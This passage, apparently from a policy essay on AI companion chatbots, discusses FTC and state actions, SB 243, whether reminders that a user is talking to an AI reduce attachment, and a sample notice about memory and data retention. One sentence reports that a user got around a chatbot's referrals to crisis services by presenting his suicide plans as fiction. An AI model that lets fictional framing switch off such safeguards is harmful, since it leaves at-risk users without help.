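In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they measure harm to children, what they tell users and parents, and how they use personal information from conversations. Such orders don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Later that year, Knox and colleagues described the investigation as preliminary. Findings could take years, since the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. Advocates have separately complained to the FTC that Replika overwhelms new users with declarations of love.

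State governments have been more combative. Texas is investigating whether Character.AI and other companies misleadingly present their chatbots as mental health care. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reports that Kentucky has sued a companion company. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. These claims are still unproven, and each seems to be mainly about safety or false impressions of care, not undisclosed memory.

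Users can also sue under SB 243, which lets anyone injured by a violation claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law doesn't require companies to disclose memory, so users can't sue under it over undisclosed memory. Under ordinary injury law, someone who grieves for a companion after an update would have a difficult case. Knox and colleagues explain that American courts offer few remedies for purely emotional harm, and usually only when a company's conduct was outrageous.

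Video game, fast food and social media companies have all faced claims that they failed to warn people. One successful defence was that the risk was too obvious to need a warning. AI companion companies could plausibly argue that everyone knows Replika isn't human, but it would be much harder to argue that everyone knows a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from.

### Whether reminders work

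The same point is the main objection to reminders. If users already know that they are talking to an AI, a daily reminder gives them no new information. The stories of attached users mostly support this. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was and still wanted privacy with it. Muldoon and Parke explain such reactions with the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. For example, someone may flinch at a film monster they know is only an image. If attachment to companions works the same way, correcting people's beliefs won't do much to change it.

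Some users in the interview studies found it helpful to be reminded that a companion was an AI, and others hated it. None of them was responding to the standard notices that California and New York now require, so their reactions can't show whether such notices reduce dependence, have no effect or upset people who are already lonely.

The timing may also be wrong. A teenager in California who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never reach the three-hour reminder, although she might be more attached than someone who used it once for four hours. New York's daily notice would reach her, but she would probably stop reading it after a few weeks.

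Knox and colleagues are similarly unsure how effective California's safety measures will be. They mention a user who got around a chatbot's referrals to crisis services by presenting his suicide plans as fiction. Reminders are easy to provide and may help very young users or people who have begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious, which is a reasonable argument for keeping them but doesn't show that they are sufficient.

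The evidence that telling people about memory affects them is slightly better. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the way a chatbot presented itself, including what it said about memory, changed how comfortable some people felt but not how honest they said they were. Many people also have false beliefs about what chatbots remember, whereas few adults who install a companion app think humans write its replies.

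A notice that covers only what the model can recall might reassure people and lead them to share more than they would if they knew about the company's records.

### A model notice

A useful notice would therefore cover the model's recall and the company's records separately, and warn people about what they could lose. The example below is for an imaginary companion app, and its terms and numbers are invented.

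> **About your companion's memory (illustration only).** You are talking to an AI. The app saves notes about you without asking first, including notes about your health and about other people. The AI reads some of these notes before it replies, but it can't search your old chats. It may miss things you have told it, and its notes may be wrong or out of date. You can read, correct and delete the notes in Settings. We store your chats until you delete them, and for up to 30 days afterwards, or longer if the law requires it. Turning memory off doesn't delete your chats. Our staff read a small sample of chats for safety. We don't sell your chats. We sometimes replace the AI model, and your companion may then seem different, even if it has the same notes. We will warn you at least 60 days before a planned change or closure, unless we have to act sooner for safety or legal reasons. You can download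 your chats and notes at any time, but another app may not be able to recreate your companion.

The app should show this notice before the first conversation. Knox and colleagues recommend that companies publish a plan for closing a product when they launch it, and tell users that it could close before they become deeply attached. Someone who reads the notice's last paragraph on her first day can decide how much to invest in the companion, which is harder after a year. The app should show the notice again whenever one of its statements changes, with the change marked. If it appeared every three hours, people would soon dismiss it without reading.

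The notice should also come from the app, not the companion. A character that interrupts a conversation about someone's mother to explain data retention would probably upset some people, as a companion's reminder that it was an AI upset a man in Chen and Hiniker's study. A short message when the system saves something sensitive, as Zaman and Hoque suggest, could then tell users about individual memories.

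Many users will skip even a short notice, so a company should test whether people understand it. Researchers could show one group this notice, another only the sentence "You are talking to an AI", and a third nothing, then ask everyone whether the companion will know about today's conversation tomorrow, whether the company will still have the chat if they turn memory off, and whether an update could change the companion's personality. If the group shown the full notice doesn't answer more questions correctly than the other two, the company should rewrite it. The same study could record how much people confided and how attached they became, since a notice might improve their understanding without changing either.

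Even if users understood more, the company would keep its power. Muldoon and Parke's objection would remain, because a developer that gives 60 days' warning still makes the decision alone.

A specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. Many American states ban deceptive business practices, so a company that promised 60 days' warning and gave 15 could face a stronger case than one that had promised nothing. This gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. A law could address this by requiring all three parts of the notice and setting a minimum warning period for planned changes, with an exception for urgent safety problems.
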